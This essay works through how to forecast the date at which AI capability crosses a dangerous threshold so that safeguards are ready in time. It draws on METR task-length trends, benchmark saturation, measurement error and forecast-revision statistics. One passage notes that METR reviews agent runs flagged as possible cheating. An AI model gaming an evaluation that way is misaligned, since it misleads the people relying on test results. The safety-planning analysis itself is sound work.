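The first two errors are small compared with the measurement uncertainty, but the third is not. Even with the fastest doubling time in the 95% interval, the trend would have reached only 21 hours by November 2026. Task length doubled about every 131 days between o3 and the latest update, so most of the 11-month error arose because the forecast pace was wrong from the start or the real pace changed soon afterwards.

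Going from 40 hours to 167 hours takes about two more doublings. At the current pace, models would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, two years before the central estimate. Even if progress slowed now to the old pace, they would reach it around January 2028, several months before the predicted range begins. Kwa and colleagues had warned that most of their uncertainty came from things the calculation left out, such as future changes in the trend. They also noted that if the faster 2024–2025 trend continued, models might reach 167 hours in late 2026 or 2027.

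In the running example, the planner expects models to reach the threshold in 24 months. METR's trend predicted that models would take 921 days to go from 110 minutes to 40 hours, but they took 583. If the planner's forecast were off by the same proportion, models would reach the threshold around month 15. The formula from the previous section gives roughly an 11% chance that capability will have risen by the full 24 points by then, so a planner who tolerates a 10% risk would have had safeguards ready only just in time.

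The size of the miss depends on how well METR can measure long tasks. According to Faisal, the human completion times for METR's new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The task lengths were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. If an error of that size affected only the new tasks, the true figure could be about 17 hours, and the trend would be about three months late instead of 11.

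Some forecasts of task length were too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant models reaching a task length of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The eight-hour figure was a scenario, not a central forecast, but anyone who had planned around it would have started safeguard work too early.

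### Why the errors are hard to compare

Forecasts made a year ahead were reasonable, while forecasts made three years ahead were often far off. This fits the theory that error grows with the horizon, but the record is too uneven to show how fast.

The forecasts use different units, and even a percentage point doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. On the S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues used, a model near the top of a benchmark needs a much larger improvement in its rating to gain each extra point than a model near the middle. Converting scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, can adjust for this. On that scale, the 7-point error on SWE-bench Verified and the 13-point error on OSWorld are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.57.

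Task length has a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the task lengths of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were improving across the easier range should overestimate later progress. METR's trend underestimated it, so this unevenness in the scale alone can't explain the error.

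*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, nobody can say whether a 10-point error on one test is larger than a 10-point error on another, and a curve of error against horizon has no clear meaning. The objection is weaker for safeguard planning, because a planner who needs to know when AI will reach a particular test score can compare errors in months, without assuming that every point is worth the same.

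Part of the gap in error between the one-year and three-year forecasts may come from who was forecasting. The survey respondents were AI enthusiasts, while the superforecasters were generalists. In the tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on AI at the same horizon.

The effect of when a forecast was made is harder to separate from the effect of its horizon. The tournament took place before the acceleration of 2024 and the survey after it. A one-year forecast made in early 2024 might have missed badly, and a three-year forecast made during a steady period might have done well. Longer horizons give the pace of progress more time to change, but one acceleration isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

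### Mostly too low, on tests with clear answers

The errors in this record look more like a bias toward underestimating progress than random spread. Models exceeded expectations on Cybench, OSWorld, all four tournament questions and METR's trend. They fell clearly short only on SWE-bench Verified and against the fast scenario's predictions for 2025.

Planners could move every forecast date earlier. On METR's record since o3, multiplying the predicted waiting time by about 0.63 would have removed the error. But that number comes from one period of acceleration, and a planner who applied it just as progress slowed would start safeguard work too early. Starting too early usually does less harm than starting too late, which supports making some correction but doesn't establish how large it should be.

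The bias may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those subjects, which suit training by trial and error because computers can check the answers. Progress may have been steadier where success is harder to check. However, respondents also underestimated OpenAI's biological risk level, which is a partial counterexample.

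The same forecasts look too high when compared with a different outcome. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) derived task-length estimates from Epoch AI's index and compared them with data on how models perform on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which is shorter than the usual 50% figure. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In the same comparison, the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high.

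Part of that gap may arise because METR mostly times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues compared completion times on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the companies' figures reflect how long an experienced employee would take, the two measures would differ a great deal even for the same model. Work inside a company is also messier than an automatically scored test. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and that its staff judged none of the results good enough to use.

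Whether a forecast is likely to be too early or too late depends on what the threshold measures. Forecasts of Cybench performance were too low, so a safeguard that has to be ready when models can find and exploit software flaws may be needed sooner than forecast. If the safeguard has to be ready when models can run a research project without help, benchmark trends may point to a date that is too early. Stating the threshold as a test score makes forecasting easier, but the hard part is then deciding which score corresponds to real danger.

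### What a clean test would need

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and found that the public data could not support the analysis. Costa instead audited a selection of 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026, and proposed five checks for any dated forecast:

- Is it clear what the forecast is about?
- Do enough systems have measurements of both the predictor and the outcome?
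- Has someone put successive versions of a benchmark on a common scale?
- Does the record include the test conditions, such as the tools and computing power available to the model?
- Does the stated uncertainty allow for results that share a source?

Only seven of the 62 systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR task length. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the weights private, 19 had no compute estimate. All 35 open-weight systems had one, but METR had not measured any of them. Seven systems are too few to test whether error grows more slowly with the forecast horizon when forecasts are based on training compute instead of dates.

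New versions of a benchmark can change the apparent pace of progress. For seven systems that METR measured with both the first and second versions of its task set, Costa found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If that held across the whole record, a doubling time of 207 days would become about 172 days without any change in the models. The 95% range for the factor is wide, from 1.02 to 1.39, because so few systems were measured on both versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between the two scales would require about 31 systems.

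Most of the measurements also come from METR's second task set, which supplied 52 of the 71 substantive results in the audit (73%). If those tasks are unusually easy or hard for AI, all 52 results are biased, and more results from the same tasks won't reveal the bias.

A clean test would put the same question to the same forecasters at several horizons. They might predict a score for the end of 2029 three years, two years, one year and six months beforehand, with the tasks and computing budget unchanged. Each time, they would give a full probability distribution. The organisers could then check whether about 80% of outcomes fell inside the 80% ranges, and whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low. They would also compare the human forecasts with a simple trend line, and retest a group of older models whenever they replaced the benchmark.

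A test for forecaster bias would have to cover many outcomes and several separate periods, because a single acceleration in AI progress can make every forecaster look biased. At a three-year horizon, a decade contains only three non-overlapping periods. Benchmarks with a low ceiling would be of little use, since forecasts become accurate automatically once scores can barely rise.

The Forecasting Research Institute has parts of such a test under way. More questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, which will show how accurately the same participants forecast about eight years ahead, though on different questions. The institute also plans to survey a panel of experts repeatedly about AI progress. If it keeps the questions and measurements fixed, the panel could show how much more accurate the same people become as a date gets closer.

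## How the error in the crossing date shrinks, and where it stops shrinking

As models get closer to a threshold, a planner's error in forecasting the crossing date shrinks in months but grows as a share of the time left. At some point the error stops shrinking even in months, because nobody can measure today's models exactly or say precisely at which score a model becomes dangerous.

### From points to months

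Dividing a level error by the pace turns it into a date error. Doing this to the formula for level error gives the standard deviation of the crossing date:

date error ≈ (K/μ) × √(T + T²/m)

Here T is the expected time left (the capability gap divided by the pace), m is the number of months of data, and K/μ is the volatility in months of progress. In the running example K/μ is 1.5, so a typical monthly surprise equals a month and a half of ordinary progress.

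| Expected time left | Date error | Share of the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10.4 months | 43% |
| 12 months | 6.4 months | 53% |
| 6 months | 4.1 months | 68% |
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 92% |

Each time the wait until the crossing date halves, the error in the forecast date falls by only about a third, because months of fast and slow progress have less chance to cancel out over a shorter period.

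When choosing a margin, the error in months matters more than the error as a share of the time remaining, because the safeguard takes six months to build however far away the threshold is. The share matters when the planner wants to rule out a crossing in the next few weeks. They nearly can if the forecast crossing is 24 months away, but not if it is three months away.

These figures assume that the planner estimates the pace from only the latest 24 months of data. Using all the older data as well would lower the errors at 12, 6 and 3 months to 6.0, 3.9 and 2.7. The gain is small because most of the error near the threshold comes from shocks that haven't happened yet.

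### Where dividing by the pace works

A random walk's *first-passage time* is the time it takes to first reach a fixed level. When the pace is known and constant, this time follows the inverse Gaussian distribution, which *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper, traces to Erwin Schrödinger's work in 1915. The inverse Gaussian corresponds to date error, while an ordinary Gaussian, or bell curve, corresponds to level error because it describes where the walk will be on a fixed date.

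*Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) gives the mean and variance for a walk with a volatility of 1. For a volatility of K they become:

mean = gap/μ

variance = gap × K²/μ³

The gap equals μ × T, so the variance of the crossing date is (K/μ)² × T and its standard deviation is (K/μ)√T. The first term in the date-error formula is therefore exact if the planner knows the pace. In the running example, that term is 7.3 months at the start.

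The second term, T²/m, is an approximation, because the time left is inversely proportional to the pace. The planner's estimate of 1 point a month has a standard error of about 0.3. If the true pace is 0.3 points lower, models arrive nearly 11 months late, and if it is 0.3 points higher, they arrive between five and six months early. The formula gives 7.3 months in both directions, so it understates how late models could arrive.

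The approximation breaks down if the true pace might be close to zero. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (2026) notes that without drift, the first-passage time has infinite mean and variance. In the running example, with 24 months of data, the chance that the true pace is zero or negative is only about one in 1,800. With six months of data, it would be about one in 20, and a single figure for the date error would be nearly uninformative.

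A bell curve around the expected crossing date works badly very close to the threshold. With three months left and an error of 2.8 months, it gives a 14% chance that the crossing has already happened, even though the planner has just measured the models and found them short of the threshold.

The earlier calculations understate the chance of an early crossing, which is the dangerous kind. They used the chance that capability will be above the threshold on a given date, but a model that reaches the threshold in month 13 has crossed it even if the random walk dips below it again by month 15. In the running example, there is an 11% chance that capability is 24 points higher in month 15, but about a 13% chance that it has reached that level at some point by then. The difference of two percentage points is small, but it matters to a planner who tolerates a 10% risk.

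### The cone of uncertainty in software projects

Software managers have a more hopeful picture of how estimates improve, called the "cone of uncertainty", which Barry Boehm introduced and Steve McConnell popularised. In this picture, the range around an estimate is wide at the start of a project and narrows as the work goes on. According to *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), a paper from McConnell's company, Construx, the cone's width is the error in estimates made by skilled estimators at various stages.

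The original cone was based on less data than that suggests. *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a book chapter on the history of the idea, cites a footnote in Boehm's 1981 book which says that he set the ranges subjectively. He intended the widest range to be right within a factor of four 80% of the time.

Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, checked the idea against project records from the software company Landmark Graphics. Little's *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty* gives the sample as more than one hundred commercial projects. Errors in estimated duration followed a lognormal distribution, so they are better described as multiples of the estimate than as fixed numbers of weeks. The range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the project.

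If that range is a multiple of the time remaining, Little's projects fall between the cone and the random walk. Their error in weeks would halve whenever the time remaining halved, so their relative error would stay constant. In the running example, the relative error roughly doubles as the time remaining falls from 24 months to three. The comparison is loose because a project manager can cut features to meet a date, while a safeguard planner has no similar control over other companies' models.

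Little's result may be more useful for estimating the safeguard's lead time than for forecasting the crossing date. Building a safeguard is a project, often a software project, and Little cites an industry report in which only 20% of projects finished on time against their original plan. A planner with a fairly good crossing date can still be late if the six-month lead time is too short, and the error in that lead time may not shrink much until the work is nearly done.

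### The same mistake costs fewer months when progress is fast

Kwa and colleagues gave a useful example of how level errors turn into date errors. Even if all their measurements were off by a factor of 10, Kwa and colleagues wrote, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of 10 sounds enormous, but it is only 3.3 doublings. Its size in months depends on how long each doubling takes:

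| Doubling time | Where it comes from | A tenfold error in months |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Slow end of METR's interval for 2019–2025 | 26 |
| 207 days | METR's central estimate for 2019–2025 | 23 |
| 143 days | METR's tasks, 2024 models only | 16 |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 12 |
| 70 days | SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | 8 |

The last row comes from a different benchmark, which also times people differently. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who already has a few hours' experience with the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate how long an outside contractor would need for the easier tasks, which could make the doubling time look too short. A planner who used the 70-day figure would then underestimate the date error.

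An error of 12 months matters little for a claim about the next decade. But it is twice the lead time in the running example, so it could easily determine whether the safeguard is ready in time.

How much of the tenfold error matters also depends on how the planner defines the threshold. METR's measurement errors are highly correlated across models, because a task set that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's measured task length. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in any single model's score. A shared error cancels out if the threshold is a score on METR's tasks, since it affects today's score and the future one alike, but the whole error remains if the threshold is real work of a certain length.

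Faster progress generally reduces the date error, but it also brings the threshold closer. Suppose the pace in the running example were 2 points a month instead of 1. With the same volatility, the date error at the start would fall from 10.4 months to 3.2. If volatility rose with the pace, as it does across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, the error would be about 5 months. Either way, the planner would have 12 months left instead of 24, and the safeguard would still take six months.

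### Noise in measuring today's models

So far the planner has known today's level exactly, but real measurements are imprecise, and waiting does not remove that error.

In February 2026, for example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the pace in METR's latest update, or more than two years at the older pace of one doubling every 207 days.

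If a planner in February 2026 had set the threshold at a task length of 40 hours, with task length doubling every 3.6 months, the crossing would have been a little over six months away by the central estimate of current task length. It would have been between ten and eleven months away at the low end of the interval, and already past at the high end. No forecasting method could have narrowed this range, because the uncertainty was about current capability.

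The published interval also omits some errors. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the models' task lengths by 28–47%. At the current pace, that increase would make the crossing date for a threshold set in hours one to two months earlier. A systematic error of a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between people, would move the date by more than four months.

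Measurements can change without a new model, as they did in March 2026 when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published figures. Measurements also arrive late. METR runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs in all, and people then review the runs that software or other staff have flagged as possible cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and publication can take much longer. METR also skips some models. When it updated its results page in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no measurement.

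### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, with an upper end 5.5 times the estimate and a lower end less than half of it. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. METR had plenty of short tasks to show that Opus 4.6 could do more than five hours' work, but few long enough to establish an upper limit.

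Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. For many of the longest tasks, no one had timed a person doing the work, so the lengths were often informed guesses. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

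This is *saturation*, and it gets worse as models improve. Evaluators build a benchmark around what current models find difficult. Safeguard planners most need good measurements when models are near a dangerous level, but by then the models may be solving nearly everything in the benchmark, which makes its measurements less accurate.

METR has added harder tasks, but the title of the November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some that are much longer and some that are more open-ended, such as scoring philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people. The open-ended tasks cover work that the old set left out, but they make a single score harder to interpret because a model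 can be far ahead on programming and behind on judgement.

Longer tasks also cost more to time, because one attempt at a 40-hour task takes a person a full working week and METR prefers to average several successful attempts. Preparing these tasks takes time, so an evaluator who starts only when the old ones are nearly exhausted will have a period with no reliable measurement.

### What the reanalysis of task lengths adds

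Intervals like METR's also depend on an assumption about how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the curve from data on 228 tasks in 79 groups of related tasks, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

The new method gave substantially different estimates for six models with task lengths of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. An interval calculated by assuming the shape of the scale can therefore be too narrow. The new estimates predicted success on tasks not used in the fitting better overall by all 12 measures, though the difference for most individual models was too small to be sure of.

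A small improvement can carry a model all the way across a flat stretch, so thresholds of 5 and 25 minutes would have had nearly the same crossing date, although they are more than two doublings apart. On a steep stretch, one doubling can take much longer than the trend predicts.

The three methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so the flat stretch is no longer a serious problem for measuring the frontier. The difficulty is with tasks longer than about 30 hours, where this dataset ends. The scale could be flat or steep there, and a straight-line method would not detect it.

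Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. A team can split a month-long project into parts, though several people can't usefully share the work of fixing a single bug. If very long tasks are mostly collections of shorter ones, models that reliably manage 80 hours of work might soon manage projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. But if it worked even partly, models would reach a threshold of several months' work much sooner after the two-week threshold than the doubling time implies.

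Nguyen and Fithian's model also treats repeated runs as partly redundant. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would have had the same result every time, but 83% did. Rerunning the same tasks therefore adds less information than the same number of independent runs would, and adding new tasks is more useful.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model a general ability score, which isn't measured in human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published figures almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore track the models' general ability better than the length of task they can do, so a planner could define the threshold as success on a fixed set of worrying tasks, without converting it to hours.

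### Jumps between models and hidden ability

New models raise capability in steps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's time-horizon estimate rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That is 1.3 doublings, or around nine months of progress at the pace of one doubling every 207 days. In November 2026, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

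The record rises only when a new model is released, which limits how precisely anyone can forecast the crossing date. Suppose that in the running example developers release a record-setting model every three months, and the record is now 3 points below the threshold. The next model has roughly an even chance of crossing it. If that model falls short, the planner has at least three more months. Averaging the two possible dates gives a date between releases, when no crossing can happen.

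A developer has an advantage over a government or an outside researcher in forecasting the crossing date, because it knows its own release schedule and can test a model during training. But it also has to plan for an earlier date, because a thief can steal the weights before release. Someone who works only from public scores may be forecasting the release date instead of the earlier date that matters, when the model made the crossing inside the company.

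A different kind of error arises when a test misses some of a model's ability. Before scoring a model, METR chooses software that lets the model use tools, tries the setup on a small set of practice tasks and fixes obvious problems. Somebody else may later find a better setup, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. If better tools add 3 points to an existing model's score in the running example, the estimated crossing date immediately moves 3 months earlier. A model released last spring could even have crossed the threshold already.

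This error is mostly one-sided. New prompts and tools often reveal that a model can do more than people thought, but they can't make it less capable than a fair test has already shown. A planner should therefore subtract an allowance for this bias from the gap rather than widen the margin on both sides.

A model's task length can also depend heavily on the instructions it receives. In March 2026, Cotra pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months. Cotra thought agents already had a task length of more than 100 hours on tasks like these, while the best estimate on METR's own tasks was 12 hours. How carefully somebody describes the job can therefore make a difference of three doublings, or 11 months at the current pace.

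### Which score marks the danger?

Even with a perfect measurement, the planner needs to know which score corresponds to the threshold. Measuring at a 50% success rate is a convention. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length models could handle at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%, and that it doubled at almost the same rate. If a dangerous use requires 80% reliability, the crossing comes 2 to 2.6 doublings later than on the 50% measure, which is seven to nine months at the current pace and 14 to 18 months at the old one.

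The later date isn't necessarily right. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the dangerous task belongs to the first group, a model with a middling average success rate can already do it every time.

The crossing date shifts further depending on whether it is based on benchmarks or real work. Naam found 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmark-based task lengths and the internal figures of OpenAI and Google, which equal about 18 and 19 months at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the benchmark and real-work dates will keep moving apart, and more benchmark data would not bring them together.

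Doubt about the crossing date can last until the threshold is crossed, or even longer. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company meets it if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same policy and METR's investigation of the company that Anthropic had probably met it already.

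The evidence allows both readings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate as roughly twice the earlier pace, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the threshold of 2 is in the middle. METR had unusually deep access, yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

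A threshold defined by pace is especially hard to date. In the running example, suppose the pace doubles from 1 to 2 points a month while volatility stays at 1.5 points. Even a planner who knew the old pace exactly would need about nine months of new data for the difference to reach two standard errors. A planner who had estimated the old pace from 24 months of data would need about 14 months. The planner could instead act on an expected doubling, as Anthropic's wording allows, but that again relies on a forecast.

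### How the error can rise near a threshold

Measurement noise and doubt about the threshold fit into the formula as two more variances. Call the standard deviation of the measurement error S and that of the doubt about the threshold D, both in points. If they are independent of each other and of future shocks, then:

date error ≈ (1/μ) × √(K²(T + T²/m) + S² + D²)

The first part disappears as T falls to zero. The others remain, so the error can't fall below √(S² + D²)/μ. (Noise in past scores also distorts the estimated pace. That effect is small here, adding about 0.2 months at the start when S is 1 point.)

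On Epoch AI's index, an uncertainty range about four points wide implies an S of roughly 1 point. The running example uses a D of 4 points, or four months of progress, which is modest compared with the seven to nine months between 50% and 80% success. In the last column below, S grows from 1 point to 2, 4 and then 6 as the benchmark saturates.

| Expected time left | Shocks and pace only | With S = 1 and D = 4 | With D = 4 and S growing to 6 |
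|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10.4 months | 11.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 12 months | 6.4 months | 7.6 months | 7.8 months |
| 6 months | 4.1 months | 5.8 months | 7.0 months |
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 5.0 months | 7.7 months |

If measurement error stays constant, waiting still reduces the error in the crossing date, but by less and less. Waiting from 24 months before the crossing to 12 months before removes 3.6 months of error, while waiting from 6 months before to 3 removes less than one month. About 4.1 months of error would remain at the threshold.

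With a saturating benchmark, the error in the crossing date falls to a low point and then rises. As the forecast horizon shortens from six months to three, future shocks and uncertainty about the pace contribute less error, but the measurement worsens faster than those contributions shrink. An S of 6 points is high but not unreasonable. The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, or 3.3 months at the current pace and 6.3 months at the 207-day pace.

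A planner can avoid some of this by combining the newest score with an earlier one. In the last column, the score from three months earlier had an error of 4 points. Carrying it forward at the average pace gives today's level to within about 4.9 points, which is better than the new measurement. Weighting the two estimates by their precision reduces the date error from 7.7 months to about 6.2, so it keeps falling.

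That calculation assumes the two measurements have independent errors. If both come from the same tasks, they probably share some error, so combining them helps less. A second test built from different tasks would do more to reduce S. Reducing D takes another kind of work, such as trials of whether people with a model's help can carry out the dangerous task. A planner can start this work long before any model is close to the threshold.

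## Revising the forecast at regular intervals

Repeating the forecast every few months works best when the planner follows the same steps each time. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether the forecast date moved because of news about AI or because the planner changed the method.

### One review, step by step

At each review, the planner should:

1. Measure the capability gap, using the newest models.
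2. Re-estimate the pace and the volatility.
3. Recalculate the range of likely crossing dates.
4. Record how far the forecast has moved, and why.
5. Compare the gap with the *trigger*, the capability gap at which safeguard work must begin.

Suppose the planner in the running example holds the first review after three months. The planner expected models to gain 3 points, but they gained 5, so the gap to the threshold is 19 points instead of 21. Models have now gained 29 points in 27 months, which raises the estimated pace from 1 point a month to 1.07. At that pace, they would reach the threshold in about 17.7 months, so the expected crossing date moves from month 24 to between months 20 and 21. The standard deviation of that date falls from 10.4 months to 7.6.

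About two months of that shift come from the extra 2 points, and a little over one month comes from the faster estimated pace. The planner should record the two parts separately, because extra points bring every later threshold forward by about the same amount, while a faster pace brings distant thresholds forward more than near ones.

The planner starts safeguard work if the gap is at or below the trigger, and otherwise waits for the next review. The next section calculates the trigger.

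The first step can take longer than the interval between reviews. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A planner should date each measurement by when the model existed, then add the progress that has probably happened since.

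### Where the uncertainty goes

At the start of the running example, the forecast of capability in month 24 has a variance of 1.5² × (24 + 24²/24), or 108. Twelve months later, the variance falls to 1.5² × (12 + 12²/24), or about 40, if the planner uses the latest 24 months of data, and to 36 if the planner uses all 36 months.

The other 72 has gone into revisions that the planner has already made. With all the data kept, the original 108 resolves like this:

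| Period | Variance resolved | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 43 | 40% |
| Months 7–12 | 29 | 27% |
| Months 13–18 | 21 | 19% |
| Months 19–24 | 15 | 14% |

The early months reduce the uncertainty in the forecast the most, because they improve the estimate of the pace of progress while it still has to be projected far ahead. The last six months reduce it the least, and the information comes too late to help because the safeguard takes six months to build and work must already be under way.

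Researchers who study inventories have a general version of this, the *martingale model of forecast evolution*. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. David Heath and Peter Jackson published the model in 1994, and Toktay and Wein (1999), in *Analysis of a Forecasting-Production-Inventory System with Stationary Demand*, note that Graves and colleagues had developed a version of it independently in 1986. It follows the successive forecasts of one outcome, such as demand in month t:

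update in month s = forecast made in month s − forecast made in month s − 1

If each forecast is the best estimate given everything known at the time, the updates average zero and are uncorrelated. Their variances then add up to the variance of the original forecast's error, as they do in the table. The model describes how existing forecasts change rather than producing new ones, so it works for expert judgement as well as for formulas. The user only has to use past updates to estimate their size and how they are related.

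Heath and Jackson studied how much safety stock, the reserve against unexpected demand, a manufacturer should hold for five products at eight distribution centres. Jiang's *Modeling the Evolution of Demand Forecasts with Application to Safety Stock Analysis* describes the monthly cycle: forecast several months of demand, plan production, carry out only the current month's part of the plan, then forecast again. In one example of the manufacturer's traditional forecasts, 62% of the variability resolved only in the month of sale. In an example using a statistical method, that share was 12%, and 34% had resolved three months ahead. The simulated manufacturer could cut its safety stock and still fill nearly as many orders when it used the statistical forecasts, but cutting it under the traditional forecasts brought little benefit.

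A planner's margin serves the same purpose as safety stock. Better forecasts reduce the margin only if they resolve uncertainty before the work has to start. Heath and Jackson had years of past forecasts for dozens of product and location combinations, but someone planning AI safeguards may have fewer than ten past updates to learn from.

### How much history to use

In the second step, the planner decides how many months of data to use. A shorter window shows a change of pace sooner but gives a noisier estimate of it. The last two columns below assume that six months ago the pace in the running example rose from 1 point a month to 2.

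| Window | Error 12 months ahead if the pace is constant | Estimated pace after the doubling | Error 12 months ahead after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.4 points | 1.25 | 11.0 points |
| 12 months | 7.3 points | 1.5 | 9.5 points |
| 6 months | 9.0 points | 2 | 9.0 points |

A 12-month window looks like a reasonable compromise. It adds about one point of error if the pace has not changed and removes one and a half points if the pace has doubled. The six-month window does best after a doubling, but it would show the pace doubling by chance about 5% of the time.

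The choice of window matters just as much with real data. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated that METR's task length had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. A year of growth at the 135-day rate multiplies task length by 6.5, while a year at the 210-day rate multiplies it by 3.3. The data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by progress at nearly the old rate. But progress sped up further, and by November 2026 task length was doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so even the shortest window had given too slow a pace.

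Knowing why the pace changed can help a planner decide whether to assume it will continue. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a large share of computing spending and could no longer grow so fast. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

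A total can also start growing faster when none of its parts do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. A planner who sees the record score accelerating should check whether each developer has sped up or a faster-improving one has taken the lead.

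### Are the revisions predictable?

Planners often revise their forecasts too slowly. Suppose new data justify moving the crossing date four months earlier, but the planner finds that drastic and moves it by two months, then by one at the next review, then by half a month. Planners can check for this mistake by looking at whether their later revisions were predictable from the first.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test. A forecast is *efficient* if it uses all the information available when the forecaster makes it. A weaker requirement is that it uses the information in past forecasts, in which case neither later revisions nor the final error should be correlated with earlier revisions. The test can be a simple regression:

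this revision = a + b × previous revision + noise

For an efficient forecast, a and b are both zero. A positive b means the forecaster reacts too little at first, and a negative b means they react too much and then reverse course. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. *Forecasting Efficiency* followed *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, which examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. Those forecasts were also slow to reflect news.

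A forecasting method can also produce predictable revisions. If the pace in the running example is constant, a planner who uses only the latest 24 months of data discards useful information and overreacts to recent gains. On average, about a seventh of the revision made over the first year would later reverse. A planner might accept that in order to notice a real change of pace sooner.

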